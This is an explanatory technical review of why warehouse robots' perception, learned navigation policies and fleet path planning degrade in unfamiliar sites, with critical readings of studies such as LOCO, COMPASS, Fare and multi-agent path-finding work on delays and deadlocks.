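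Transparent and shiny surfaces can mislead a robot's laser scanner, as can dust. Glass lets much of the beam through, so the scanner may measure the wall behind a glass door. At some angles the glass acts as a mirror, and the software places an obstacle where there is none. Shiny stretch wrap can deflect the beam so that nothing returns. Dust scatters light back early, which can make the robot brake unnecessarily, and it weakens reflections from objects behind it. The procurement consultancy Beroe lists dust, glare, reflective surfaces and overhanging pallets among the causes of false stops or missed hazards, but gives no figures for how often each occurs.

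How the software treats a missing echo affects both safety and speed. In an open hall, a missing echo usually means that the nearest object is out of range, so marking the area as free is reasonable. But a wrapped pallet can also return no echo, and a robot that marks the area as free may drive into it. Marking the area as unknown is safer, but a robot that slows down for every unknown cell may move very slowly through an aisle full of shiny loads.

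### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

A typical classifier computes a score zₖ for each class it knows, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 across the classes it was trained on, so it cannot output "none of these". Suppose a model is trained to recognise pallet trucks, forklifts and pallets, and gives an ordinary pallet truck scores of 2, 0 and 0 for those classes. The probability of "pallet truck" is then 79%. A new type of forklift with a long handle and a very low body might show the same features more strongly and get scores of 4, 0 and 0. The model would then classify it as a pallet truck with 96% confidence, even though it is less like the training examples than the ordinary pallet truck is.

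Training does not prevent confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, because it corrects the model's scores only for examples in the data set. On other inputs, the model extends the patterns it has learned, and its confidence does not necessarily fall as the inputs become less like the training data. Raising the confidence threshold does not help much, since it removes only the errors with low scores.

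Many detectors score each class separately, so an unfamiliar object can score low for every class, and the detector then treats it as background. *Critical Evaluation of LOCO dataset with Machine Learning* (Savas and Hinckeldeyn, 2022) reports that a trained detector shown some newer designs of forklift missed one and labelled the others as pallet trucks.

New lamps change the brightness, colour and shadows in every image taken in the hall, whereas new packaging affects only images of the packaged goods. A lighting change can therefore shift the scores for people, pallets and empty floor on the same day.

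### Warehouse image data

The detector that confused the forklifts was trained on LOCO (Logistics Objects in Context), a public dataset from the Technical University of Munich. LOCO contains 5,097 labelled images from five warehouses, with 151,427 labels in five classes: pallets, small load carriers (standard crates), stillages (metal transport frames), forklifts and pallet trucks. Of these labels, 120,445 are for pallets and only 598 are for forklifts.

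LOCO trained a detector on three warehouses and tested it on the other two. The detector's mean average precision was 41%. This measure combines recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are correct, and averages the result over the classes. Average precision was 65.0% for pallets and 31.3% for forklifts.

Savas and Hinckeldeyn later trained on four of the warehouses, tested on the fifth and reached 64.54%. The extra training warehouse may have helped, but they also tried more than 35 training runs with different settings, and the test data had a different mix from before. They seem to have chosen the best run by its score on the test warehouse, which would make the result somewhat optimistic. They give no score for new images from the four training warehouses, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost in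 an unfamiliar one.

LOCO is now several years old, but there are few alternatives. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) notes that few public datasets capture industrial warehouse conditions and that many production datasets remain proprietary. *Learning-Based Vision Systems for Semi-Autonomous Forklift Operation in Industrial Warehouse Environments* (2025) used 1,694 pallet images, only 171 of them taken in a warehouse, and set aside 15% of the images for testing. Splitting images by percentage can put photographs of the same aisle in both the training and test sets, in which case a good test score is weak evidence of how well the system will work in another building.

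### People in unfamiliar clothes and postures

Linder and colleagues at Bosch compared ways of detecting people in a food-factory warehouse. They recorded more than 55 hours with a flat safety laser, a 3D lidar and a depth camera, and labelled three minutes by hand. One scene was a busy open area where people pushed carts, sat and knelt, and the other was a narrow storeroom with one or two people standing or walking. A detection counted as correct if it was within half a metre of the person.

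The detectors' performance depended on the scene. The best flat-laser method reached an average precision of 91.2% in the storeroom but only 74.4% in the open area, where carts, brooms and the forks of other vehicles often blocked its low beam. A 3D lidar method that groups points into clusters before classifying them reached 77.1% in the open area but only 12.6% in the storeroom, because people close to a wall merged with it into one cluster.

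Camera-based detectors pretrained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, had no difficulty with people in unusual protective clothing. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it rests on three minutes of data from one site. A model trained mainly on workers in yellow vests might behave differently.

People who are kneeling or bending seem to be harder to detect than people standing upright. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) studies person detection for robots on solar construction sites. The researchers rendered 200 simulated scenes with people standing upright, then again with the same people in poses taken from real images, including kneeling and bending. A detector trained on public construction photographs found 54.6% of the standing people and about 17 percentage points fewer of the posed ones.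 Part of the reason is that a crouching person takes up less of the image. In a subset of 130 people with little overlap, the gap was 29 points, and it shrank to 18 points when the researchers reduced the standing figures to the same height as the posed ones. The detector had only 200 training images of construction sites, so the size of the drop matters more than the low scores.

The training data may also contain too few people kneeling or bending, and more filming would not fix the cause. Agarwal and colleagues use software to estimate the positions of people's joints and discard any example in which the estimate is too uncertain. By four different checks, kneeling and bending people passed this filter only 26% to 66% as often as everyone else, and they made up about 2% of the remaining examples. The researchers suggest keeping the box around the person for detector training even when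 the joint estimate fails, but they have not yet tested whether this improves detection.

### A vision system moved from a laboratory to a warehouse

*Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision system directly in a new building. The Amazon study concerns lifts that carry goods between floors on forks, not mobile robots. A damaged fork can cause a crash, so a camera photographs each fork as it passes. A trained model finds two kinds of part on the fork. The system then uses hand-written rules to check their spacing and alignment, and reports an anomaly if they are outside set limits.

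The researchers wanted to train the system in a laboratory and install it in a warehouse without labelling new images or retraining. They trained three models on 5,866 laboratory images and tested them on another 1,467. They then ran the models on 1,089 images of 20 forks in a single lift at a working warehouse, Facility B.

| Model | Laboratory: mean average precision for parts | Facility B: correct verdicts on forks | Facility B: false alarms |
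|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 96.10% | 93.39% | 6.61% |
| Mask R-CNN | 94.90% | 63.36% | 36.64% |
| RTMDet | 95.30% | 3.21% | 96.79% |

The laboratory scores differ by little more than 1 percentage point, while the warehouse scores differ by 90. The two sets measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not give the accuracy lost in the move. A few missed parts can lead to many wrong verdicts, because the rules treat a missed part as a gap in the fork. For illustration, if a fork had ten parts and the model found each one 90% of the time, it would find all ten in only 35% of images.

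Correct verdicts and false alarms add up to exactly 100% for each model, which implies that the test contained no damaged forks. A system that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The study therefore measures false alarms in a new building and does not show whether the system would catch a real fault there.

Only the choice of model has a measured benefit. Liu and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's success to its transformer architecture. The other two models use convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small local patterns. The architecture may explain the result, but Grounding DINO's pre-training also differs, and the study included only one transformer.

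The researchers worked hard to make the warehouse images resemble the laboratory ones. They compared four camera views in the laboratory and chose a frontal one that showed a single fork against a plain wall. A trigger took each picture when a fork moved through a marked part of the frame, so that the fork always appeared in a similar position. At Facility B, they had to move the camera near the existing security cameras, which put two forks in each image, so they needed extra rules to separate the forks. These measures are sensible, but their effect is unknown because the researchers did not run the models at Facility B without them.

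A second warehouse, Facility A, produced no scores. Wiring blocked the camera position near the floor, and a fisheye lens left important parts of the fork hidden. The researchers estimated that covering the varied backgrounds there would take more than 100,000 training images.

They also propose reporting a fork only after two or more alarms, and calculate that this would in theory cut false alarms from 6.61% to zero. Their figures don't support this, because each sound fork had about 54 images and averaged four false alarms. If errors are independent and alarms accumulate over all 54 images, about nine in ten sound forks would reach two alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row would work better, unless the same shadow or reflection caused both.

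The wide gap between similar-looking models is probably the most useful finding for mobile robots, because it means a laboratory ranking is a poor basis for choosing a detector. Careful control of the camera view will be harder to copy, because a robot sees a pallet from many distances and angles and against different backgrounds. The method might suit docking, where the robot approaches each cart from the same direction.

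### Better training data

The most direct remedy is to collect data at the new site, and some methods avoid most of the manual labelling. Linder and colleagues used their depth-camera detector to automatically label about 27,000 lidar frames from the same warehouse. A lidar detector trained on these labels had an average precision of 93.9% over the two test scenes, compared with 86.0% for the same design trained on road data. The two detectors' best F1 scores, which balance precision and recall at a single confidence threshold, were nearly equal (0.87 with the warehouse labels and 0.88 with road data). A working robot normally runs at one threshold, so the practical gain may be smaller than the gain in average precision.

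Yu, Talak and colleagues (2025), in *Box Pose and Shape Estimation and Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Warehouse Automation*, let a model generate its own labels. The task was to estimate the position and size of boxes for robots that pick them off shelves. A model trained only on simulated images had an average position error of 2.08 metres on real ones. The researchers then ran it on unlabelled images from warehouses of the automation company Symbotic, in three steps:

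1. The model predicts the corners of a box in the left and right images of a stereo camera.
2. An optimiser finds the box that best fits both sets of corners.
3. Software checks that the fitted box matches the outline found by a separate model, and that the corners agree between the two images. Only corners that pass become training labels.

The method reduced the error to 0.134 metres, close to the 0.111 metres of a model trained on hand-labelled images. Adding about 50,000 more unlabelled images did not reduce it further (0.135 metres). The reference positions were estimates based on hand-marked corners. The method is a good way to adapt a model to a known site, but the experiment does not show that the adapted model would work at another site, because the test images came from the same two kinds of area as the unlabelled ones.

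Synthetic images can add variety to the training data before anyone visits the new site. Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) tested them on pallet detection in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*. A detector trained on 16 real photographs had an average precision of 0.643 on familiar-looking pallets and 0.466 on pallets that were differently coloured, unusually oriented or more hidden from view. (This version of average precision requires tighter boxes than LOCO's, so the two cannot be compared.) They then rendered 500 images in each of three styles, from realistic warehouses to random scenes with strange lighting and textures such as animal fur.

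Training on synthetic images alone generally gave worse results than training on real photographs. Adding synthetic images to real photographs helped, especially when there were only 16 real ones. The random scenes helped most with unfamiliar pallets, while a half-realistic style helped most with familiar ones, so a warehouse operator may have to choose between accuracy on its current pallets and robustness to new ones. The gains were modest and sometimes no larger than the variation between training runs, and each test set contained only 20 images from a single site.

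Augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing images, takes even less work. When Savas and Hinckeldeyn rotated, shrank and shifted the LOCO images, the overall score rose from 64.54% to 64.79%, but the forklift score fell from 60.76% to 58.29%. These changes add no new forklift designs to the training data. In a separate experiment, they took 621 photographs of one yellow forklift and one yellow pallet truck in their laboratory. A detector trained on these photographs found some forklifts that the LOCO model had missed, but did badly when several forklifts were in view or some were far away, because the training photographs showed one complete vehicle at close range.

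### Several sensors and a more uniform site

As in localisation, adding a second sensor helps less when the same condition affects both. If a camera and a lidar each miss about 5% of obstacles and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle about 0.25% of the time. That figure is higher when a shared condition makes them fail together.

Suppose dust is present in 5% of cases and makes each of two sensors miss 80% of obstacles, while in clear air each misses only 1%. Each sensor still misses about 5% overall. But even if the sensors fail independently within the dust, both miss the obstacle in 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2% of all cases, about 13 times the 0.25% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. A worker kneeling behind a cart creates a similar problem in clear air, since the cart blocks the low laser and the camera model was trained on few images of people in that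 position. Depth cameras and laser scanners both rely on reflected light, so shiny wrap can make both fail, but ultrasound does not have this weakness.

If the software lets either sensor stop the robot, it misses fewer obstacles but makes more false stops. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. In the food-factory test, the best depth-camera method had an F1 score of 0.94 on its own. When Linder and colleagues simply merged its detections with those of the 3D lidar, the score was 0.93, and adding the flat laser brought it down to 0.89, because the weaker detectors contributed false alarms. The comparison covered only the camera's field of view of about 86 degrees. They recommend using the lidar outside that field of view.

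Warehouses can also reduce the variety a robot encounters. Staff can put matt strips on glass doors at the height of the robot's laser, keep loads from overhanging the aisle and replace lamps with ones of the same type. These measures address physical sensing limits that training cannot remove. Variety in the goods is harder to reduce, because suppliers choose the packaging and may change it without telling the warehouse.

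## Learned navigation outside its training sites

After a robot has located itself and detected the clear floor space around it, it must still set its speed and turning rate several times a second. Hand-written planners calculate these from a map and distance readings. A learned policy is a trained model that converts sensor data, usually camera images, directly into driving commands. It can steer badly in a building unlike those in its training data, even when localisation and obstacle detection work well.

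### How much warehouse robots rely on learned steering

Most warehouse robots probably steer without learned policies, although the evidence comes from manuals and research papers, not a count of fleets. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) describes the split between a global and a local planner, also found in MiR's manual, as the typical design. One common local planner, the dynamic window approach, simulates the combinations of speed and turn the robot could reach in the next moment and picks the combination that scores best for progress and clearance. The paper, a joint project of the robot maker Idealworks and Nvidia, compares learned policies with the planners on Idealworks' production robots and lists several steps that remain before a learned policy could go into production.

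*Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) also leaves route-finding and steering to conventional planners, in this case the standard ones in Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package. It feeds operating rules into a simulated warehouse robot's cost map, a grid that penalises routes through some areas.

However, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) mention only in passing, in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, that learned navigation models are already running on real robots, including warehouse systems. Learned fleet models such as Amazon's DeepFleet do a different job, coordinating traffic between robots.

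### Imitation and trial and error

In imitation learning, engineers record what an expert driver observed and did, and train a model to predict the expert's command from the observation. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary supervised learning. The expert can be a person with a joystick, or it can be another program. Nvidia's X-Mobility model, for example, learned by copying the planner Nav2.

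Reinforcement learning, with its reward-guided trial and error, usually takes place in simulation, where many copies of the robot can practise at once and collisions cost nothing. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, combine the two methods. They freeze X-Mobility and train a second network to correct it, so that

command = imitated command + learned correction.

The reward increases when the robot moves towards the goal or reaches it, and decreases when it collides with something. Without the imitated command, reinforcement learning had hardly converged after 1,000 episodes.

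In simulated warehouses, the correction raised a wheeled robot's success rate from 42.3% to 91.5% with a single rack, and from 37.9% to 91.8% with several racks. Each figure comes from 640 trials. The training scenes also included simulated warehouses, so the test is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar kind of building. The starting scores were lower than X-Mobility's scores in its original tests. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia attributed the drop mainly to simpler route guidance and differences in how the new simulator rendered images. Moving from one simulator to another can therefore cause a distribution shift.

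### Why small imitation errors compound

A navigation policy's own mistakes can change the distribution of its inputs, even when the building hasn't changed. Suppose every demonstration keeps to the middle of an aisle. The policy usually does the same, but once it turns slightly too far left and brings the robot 20 centimetres closer to the racks. No demonstration passed through that position, so the training data contains no example of steering back from it. The next command is more likely to be wrong, and may take the robot even further from the demonstrated path.

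To calculate the worst case, let e be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a state the expert would visit. The drive lasts T steps, and each wrong action counts as one error.

1. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most e.
2. In the worst case, the robot never returns to familiar states, so every action from step t onwards is wrong. This costs T − t + 1.
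3. Adding up all the possible starting points gives an expected cost of at most e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2.

This is roughly half of eT². The published bound is the full eT² because e is an average over the drive, and the mistakes might cluster near the start, where they do the most damage. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound grows with the square of the drive's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) adds that the total loss does grow this fast for some problems.

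Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), adds the missing states to the training data. The policy drives, the expert gives the correct action for each state the robot reached, and engineers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the data includes positions near the racks and shows how to steer away from them. If the policy's error rate is e in the states the robot itself reaches, then T steps produce about eT mistakes. With e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the two bounds are

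eT² = 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 and eT = 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1,

up to constant factors. At five to eight commands per second, 1,000 steps take about two to three minutes.

Both numbers are upper bounds and do not predict how often a real robot will go wrong. With a constant error rate of 0.0001, about 90% of drives would contain no mistakes. The large bound comes from treating the robot as never recovering in the other 10%. The comparison also uses the same e for both bounds, although a policy that must handle more kinds of state may well have a higher error rate.

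The smaller bound depends on mistakes being recoverable. Ross and colleagues write it more generally as uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an open floor, the expert can soon get the robot back on course, so u is small. If one wrong turn wedges the robot under a rack, u can be close to T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

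*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that behaviour cloning can keep error growth linear in the length of the task without extra help from the expert. This requires training with logarithmic loss, an expert that always does the same thing in the same state, and a model that can represent that expert and uses the same parameters at every step.

A robot's speeds and turning rates are continuous, so a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly. If every small difference counts as a mistake, e is close to 1 and the eT² bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures the size of the error instead, and proves that for some systems it can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even when the system is naturally stable. This result applies to smooth policies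 without complicated randomness. In the paper's simulations, predicting several actions at once helped, as did diffusion policies, which generate commands by gradually removing noise from random ones. The proof uses specially constructed systems, so it does not show that a warehouse robot would behave this way.

### From simulation to a real building

A simulator never reproduces a building exactly. Its images are too clean, the simulated wheels grip too evenly and the simulated sensors have the wrong kind of noise. A policy trained in simulation can rely on these details and then fail on a real robot, a problem called the reality gap or sim-to-real gap. Paudel distinguishes two remedies. Domain adaptation uses some data from the place where the robot will work. Domain randomisation varies the simulator so widely that the real building should look like one more variation, even though the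 policy has had no data from it.

Domain randomisation randomly varies simulator settings such as lamp brightness, floor texture, camera angle and wheel grip for each training run, and the policy learns to do well on average across them. The method only covers what engineers think to vary. If the simulator changes the lighting but makes every pallet matt, the policy gets no practice with shiny stretch wrap.

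Abi Hana and colleagues measured the gap on a real transport robot in Idealworks' research centre, a hall with racks where the company tests robots under warehouse conditions. They compared three versions of COMPASS with the company's production planners. The first version trained only on Nvidia's data, with none from the hall. The second also trained in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the hall, with 16 arrangements of obstacles and lighting. The third added a photorealistic copy of every recorded episode, made with Nvidia's Cosmos image generator. Each cell shows the success rate over about 30 trials, with collisions per trial in brackets.

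| Task | Nvidia data only | Digital twin | Twin and realistic copies | Production planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Aisle | 83.3% (0) | 96.8% (0) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Standing obstacles | 6.7% (0.28) | 54.8% (0) | 83.3% (0.24) | 100% (0) |
| Moving robots | 71.4% (0.07) | 80.0% (0.10) | 83.3% (0.08) | 100% (0) |

Only the version trained on Nvidia's data alone was tested in a building it had not seen in training. It handled open floor but almost never got through a winding course of stationary robots and dollies. On that course, a separate, hand-written laser-based safety system stopped the robot an average of 20.6 times per trial. The collision figures would probably have been worse without it.

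Results in simulation did little to predict these differences. In a simulated replica of the obstacle course, the Nvidia-only policy succeeded in 51.3% of trials. The two policies trained in the digital twin succeeded in 72.0% and 71.0%, but their success rates differed by 28.5 points in the real hall. Abi Hana and colleagues attribute this gap to the realistic images, which is plausible, but they compared only one trained policy of each kind. The best policy's figures on the obstacle course are also hard to reconcile. A collision ended a trial as a failure, so 0.24 collisions per trial should limit success to 76%, unless some trials counted several contacts.

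### General navigation models in unfamiliar places

A general navigation model is a single network trained on recordings from many robots and places, so that it can drive a new robot in a new place without retraining. GNM and its successors, ViNT and NoMaD, are well-known examples. An operator usually drives the route once and saves a series of pictures along the way. The model then compares the camera's current view with the next picture and outputs a short path towards where that picture was taken.

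Guerrier and colleagues tested these three models and two newer ones, NaviBridger and CrossFormer, on a tracked robot and a four-legged one. None of their five test sites was a warehouse. In a straight corridor less than 4 metres long, GNM and ViNT succeeded in all three trials, while the other three collided and failed to recognise the goal. On a 28-metre loop around an office, the models ran into door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. The researchers regard the office as similar to the training data, so distribution shift does not explain all of these failures.

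The most relevant test for a warehouse involved similar-looking doors. The robot had to leave through one door, pass two other open doors, and enter the third on the left. GNM finished an average of 0.9 metres from the goal, and the other models between 3 and 11 metres away. Guerrier and colleagues attribute such errors to confusion between places that look alike, which also affects laser localisation in repeated aisles. GNM, the oldest and simplest of the five, also finished closest to the goal in a snowy car park.

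NoMaD hit unfamiliar obstacles even at low speed. In *CARE*, Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) put ten plastic boxes in an area of 3.5 by 2.8 metres and let NoMaD explore it on three small robots at up to 0.2 metres per second. The robots travelled an average of 1.4 to 2.9 metres before hitting something. The researchers then added a conventional avoidance layer, which estimates distances from the camera image and uses an artificial potential field to push the planned path away from obstacles. The averages rose to 21.7, 4.6 and 8.5 metres. The robot with the same camera setup as the original models gained the most, so the benefit depends heavily on the hardware.

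Other recent trials gave similarly modest results:

- *Narrate2Nav* (2025) reports average success rates of about 58% for ViNT and NoMaD in four real scenes around people. A person had to give way to the robot in about half the trials, which the study counts as a collision. GNM's reported average of 60% leaves out a scene in which it failed completely, and would be 45% with that scene included.
- *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) tested three models without retraining them on the real robot, in rooms, halls and outdoor areas. They succeeded in 49% to 60% of trials, where success meant stopping within 1.5 metres of the target. A robot collecting a cart would need to be far more precise.
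- *NavCMPO* (2026) moved policies from simulation to a four-legged robot. The best succeeded in two thirds of trials overall but only 5 of 10 in narrow indoor spaces.

These percentages come from different tasks and robots, so they are not a basis for ranking the models against each other or against COMPASS. They also do not directly measure performance in warehouses.

### Fare: recognising an unfamiliar scene and recovering

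A policy that sometimes fails may still be useful if it can recognise trouble and recover. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *Fare*, build this ability into the policy itself. They retrain a visual navigation policy so that it compresses each image into a short list of numbers, keeps the information needed for steering, and otherwise stays close to a standard bell curve. Training minimises

steering error + β × KL,

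where β sets the balance between the two aims. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the compressed image is from the bell curve. For one number with mean m and variance 1, it is m²/2. A mean of 0.5 therefore gives a score of 0.125, while a mean of 3 gives 4.5.

While the robot drives, Fare works in three stages:

1. *Detect.* It compares the KL score with a limit calculated from ordinary drives that the researchers kept out of training. A score above the limit marks the scene as unfamiliar.
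2. *Locate.* A method called Grad-CAM calculates which parts of the network's image features raised the score, and turns the result into a heat map. Fare divides the map into left, middle and right.
3. *Recover.* If the problem is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent commands in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks for help.

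The training data consisted of 30 hours of remote-controlled driving, nearly all of it successful. The researchers first tested detection on 180 ten-second recordings, half of which ended in a failure. Half of the recordings came from new offices and gardens, and the rest from new places that resembled those in the training data. Fare separated normal scenes from failures better than the rival methods, although chairs and tables sometimes triggered it too early.

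Fare was then tested on a four-legged Spot robot with two policies, GNM and DECISION. DECISION follows paths and does not need a picture of the goal. In each pair of numbers, the first is how many of ten failures Fare detected, and the second is how many it both detected and handled correctly. When no recovery was possible, the correct response was to ask for help.

| Failure | DECISION with Fare | DECISION, random recovery | GNM with Fare |
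|---|---|---|---|
| Black camera image | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Dead end | 10 / 10 | 10 / 7 | not tested |
| Blocked path with a way out | 10 / 8 | 10 / 7 | not tested |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 9 / 8 | 9 / 5 | 9 / 7 |
| Unreachable goal picture | not tested | not tested | 10 / 10 |

The random version ignored the heat map, so comparing the two versions shows how much it helps to locate the problem. The map helped most with moving obstacles, where the version using it succeeded eight times and the random version five, but this is weak evidence with only ten trials each. The map also cut the time needed to deal with a dead end from 17.4 to 8.5 seconds. Both versions took about 2 seconds with moving obstacles. DECISION with Fare completed a 300-metre route from a cluttered indoor plaza into a park, recovering from several failures without human help.

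Wang and colleagues did not test Fare in a warehouse, and its recovery moves may work poorly there. The robot's cameras covered about 140 degrees, so it could not see behind itself, and another vehicle could pull in behind it while it was stuck. A warehouse version would need to check the space behind the robot before backing up. Wang and colleagues also do not report how often the robot raised false alarms during ordinary driving in the live trials, a figure that would matter a great deal to a busy site.

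### Broad pretraining or conventional planners

The main argument for broad pretraining is that it might save engineering work. Abi Hana and colleagues point out that conventional planners need new safety margins, speed limits and recovery settings for each type of robot and each site. These planners also treat an obstacle as an occupied cell, without identifying it or predicting how it might move. A pretrained model could learn such things once and apply them in many buildings.

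So far, the results support only part of this argument. Without data from the hall, COMPASS averaged 65.3% success over the four tasks. Raising this to 91.7% required a digital twin, 845 recorded episodes and further training, so one kind of site-specific work replaced another. All three versions started from Nvidia's pretrained model, so the study does not show how much the pretraining contributed. Training one policy for several kinds of robot can also reduce performance. In simulation, a single policy for two kinds of Idealworks robot did 5 to 22 points worse on the transport robot than a policy trained for that robot alone, although Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found almost no such loss with their four robots.

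The production planners reached every goal without a collision, but they had advantages besides their design. They used laser scanners and a map, while COMPASS had one camera and no map. The hall was also where Idealworks develops its navigation software, so the result does not show how well the planners would work at an unfamiliar site. Even with no failures in roughly 150 trials, their true failure rate could still be 2%.

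Conventional planners are easier to inspect after a failure because an engineer can look at the cost map and see which cell blocked the route. COMPASS turns images into speeds without showing where it has detected an obstacle. Abi Hana and colleagues say that a camera-based planner, in combination with the safety laser, would still have to meet safety requirements such as ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

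The evidence currently favours conventional planners for an ordinary wheeled robot in a mapped warehouse. Combining the two approaches may work better than using a learned policy alone. In simulation, none of the COMPASS policies reached a distant goal hidden behind an obstacle. When a conventional global planner supplied the route, the best of them reached the goal in every real trial.

Learned policies look more promising for robots that don't yet have a well-tuned planner. Abi Hana and colleagues propose comparing the engineering effort that learned policies and planners require on a humanoid robot with a wheeled base. They have tested their learned policies for this robot only in simulation, where the policy trained specifically for it reached 29% to 74% of its goals, depending on the building.

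## Fleet traffic under new layouts, order patterns and delays

A robot that steers perfectly will still arrive late if another robot blocks its aisle. To prevent this, fleet software assigns jobs, plans routes and sets which robot goes first at a crossing. These decisions rely on assumptions about the layout, the usual mix of orders and how punctually robots move. When one of these assumptions fails, the whole fleet can slow down without any robot making a driving error.

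### Planning routes for many robots

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of planning routes for many robots so that none of them collide. The planner represents the floor as a graph, usually a grid of cells with links between neighbours, and divides time into steps. At each step, a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. If pᵢ(t) is the cell of robot i at step t, a valid plan rules out two types of collision between any two robots i and j:

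- In a *cell collision*, both robots occupy the same cell at the same step: pᵢ(t) = pⱼ(t).
- In a *swap collision*, two neighbouring robots trade places and would meet head-on: pᵢ(t + 1) = pⱼ(t) and pⱼ(t + 1) = pᵢ(t).

The planner searches for a valid plan that is short, measured by the robots' total travel time or by when the last robot finishes. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large fleet. Warehouse robots also get a new job as soon as they finish one, so the planner has to keep revising the plan.

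Faster methods look for a good plan instead of the best one. Prioritised planning, for example, puts the robots in order and plans their paths one at a time, with each robot avoiding the paths of those before it. A bad order can leave a robot near the end with a long detour or no path.

Traditional multi-agent path finding (MAPF) algorithms assume that every robot keeps exactly to its schedule, as Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding*. Suppose robot A should leave a crossing at step 10 and robot B should enter it at step 11. If A pauses for two steps, B will try to enter while A is still there. B's safety scanner would normally stop it in time, so B would probably be delayed too, rather than crash.

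Localisation and perception failures can both cause such a pause. A robot that loses its position or brakes for a reflection falls behind schedule, which also makes the plan for nearby robots wrong.

### How one stopped robot delays others

A delay spreads when it is longer than the gap between two robots. Suppose robot A is due to clear a crossing in 20 seconds and robot B is due to reach it in 26, which leaves 6 seconds to spare. B loses no time if A is 5 seconds late, but waits 24 seconds if A is 30 seconds late. Robot C, which follows B through the next crossing with 4 seconds to spare, then waits 20 seconds. The gaps absorb most delays on a quiet floor, but they are smaller on a crowded one, so one stopped robot can delay others that never come near it.

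Software can at least make the waiting safe. Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues (2025), in *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding*, use an action dependency graph, which links every planned move to the moves that must finish before it. A robot may enter a shared cell only after it has completed its own previous move and the robot scheduled to use the cell earlier has reported leaving. The expected start of a move is therefore

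start(a) = the latest finish time among all the moves that a depends on.

This rule prevents collisions and deadlocks however late a robot is, as long as every delay eventually ends and the original plan contains no cell collisions, swaps or closed loops of robots following one another. It does not protect against errors in a robot's position. Zahrádka and colleagues built a demonstration fleet of seven small robots in which the server relied entirely on the robots' reports and did not track their locations. In a fleet like that, a robot with a localisation error could report leaving a crossing that it was still blocking.

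In a deadlock, each robot in a group is waiting for another in the group to move. Suppose robot A is due to leave a single-lane aisle just before robot B enters at the same end. If A is late and B enters anyway, they meet inside the aisle and neither can pass. Once other robots have followed them in, neither can back out. Waiting longer does not help, so the software must find a robot that can still move, or a person must clear the aisle.

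A brief pause by one robot can cause long delays. In the smallest example from Fioravantes and colleagues, one robot's destination is a cell that a second robot must cross, and the second is scheduled to go first. If the second robot pauses for a single step, the first parks in the cell and the second can never reach its destination. In a warehouse, the parked robot would usually get another job and move away, but the route stays blocked until then. In a larger example, a one-step pause by one robot makes three robots late, and each reaches a shared cell just as a line of other robots starts to cross it. Each has to wait for the whole line to pass, so the pause can delay the finish by any number of steps if the line is long enough.

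The researchers prove that a simple rule prevents this. Each robot checks the neighbouring cells before it moves and lets a delayed robot go first, and a robot that gives way then counts as delayed. With this rule, a one-step pause adds at most one step to the last robot's finishing time. For a pause of k steps, robots may have to check up to k cells away. Deadlocks can return if a pause is longer than the designers allowed for. A five-minute stop could be hundreds of steps, so the rule seems better suited to brief pauses than to breakdowns.

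Working with people makes schedules harder to keep. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *CARVS*, model a warehouse in which a robot must stand still until a human picker arrives and loads it, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. In a narrow aisle, the waiting robot blocks the others. The planner has to recalculate every robot's route whenever a wait begins or ends, and if it misses its time limit, all the robots stay where they are for the next step.

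A blocked aisle also makes a planner more likely to exceed its time limit, because the planner may have to search the whole floor to confirm that no route exists, which often takes longer than finding one. Li and colleagues report that in some simulated scenarios, standard planners completed less than 10% of the tasks they managed at their peak. They report far fewer timeouts in large simulations with their own method, which checks job assignments and swaps jobs between robots.

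### The cost of stops in a fleet of 100 robots

When a robot stops, the robots held up behind it can account for most of the lost time. Suppose 100 robots each take 4 minutes per mission. Together they have 6,000 robot-minutes an hour, enough for 1,500 missions. If 1 mission in 200 ends in a 5-minute stop that also holds up 10 other robots, the fleet loses 5 × 11 = 55 robot-minutes per stop, 50 of them from the robots held up. Spread over 200 missions, that adds 0.275 minutes to each, and throughput falls to 6,000 / 4.275, or about 1,404 missions an hour.

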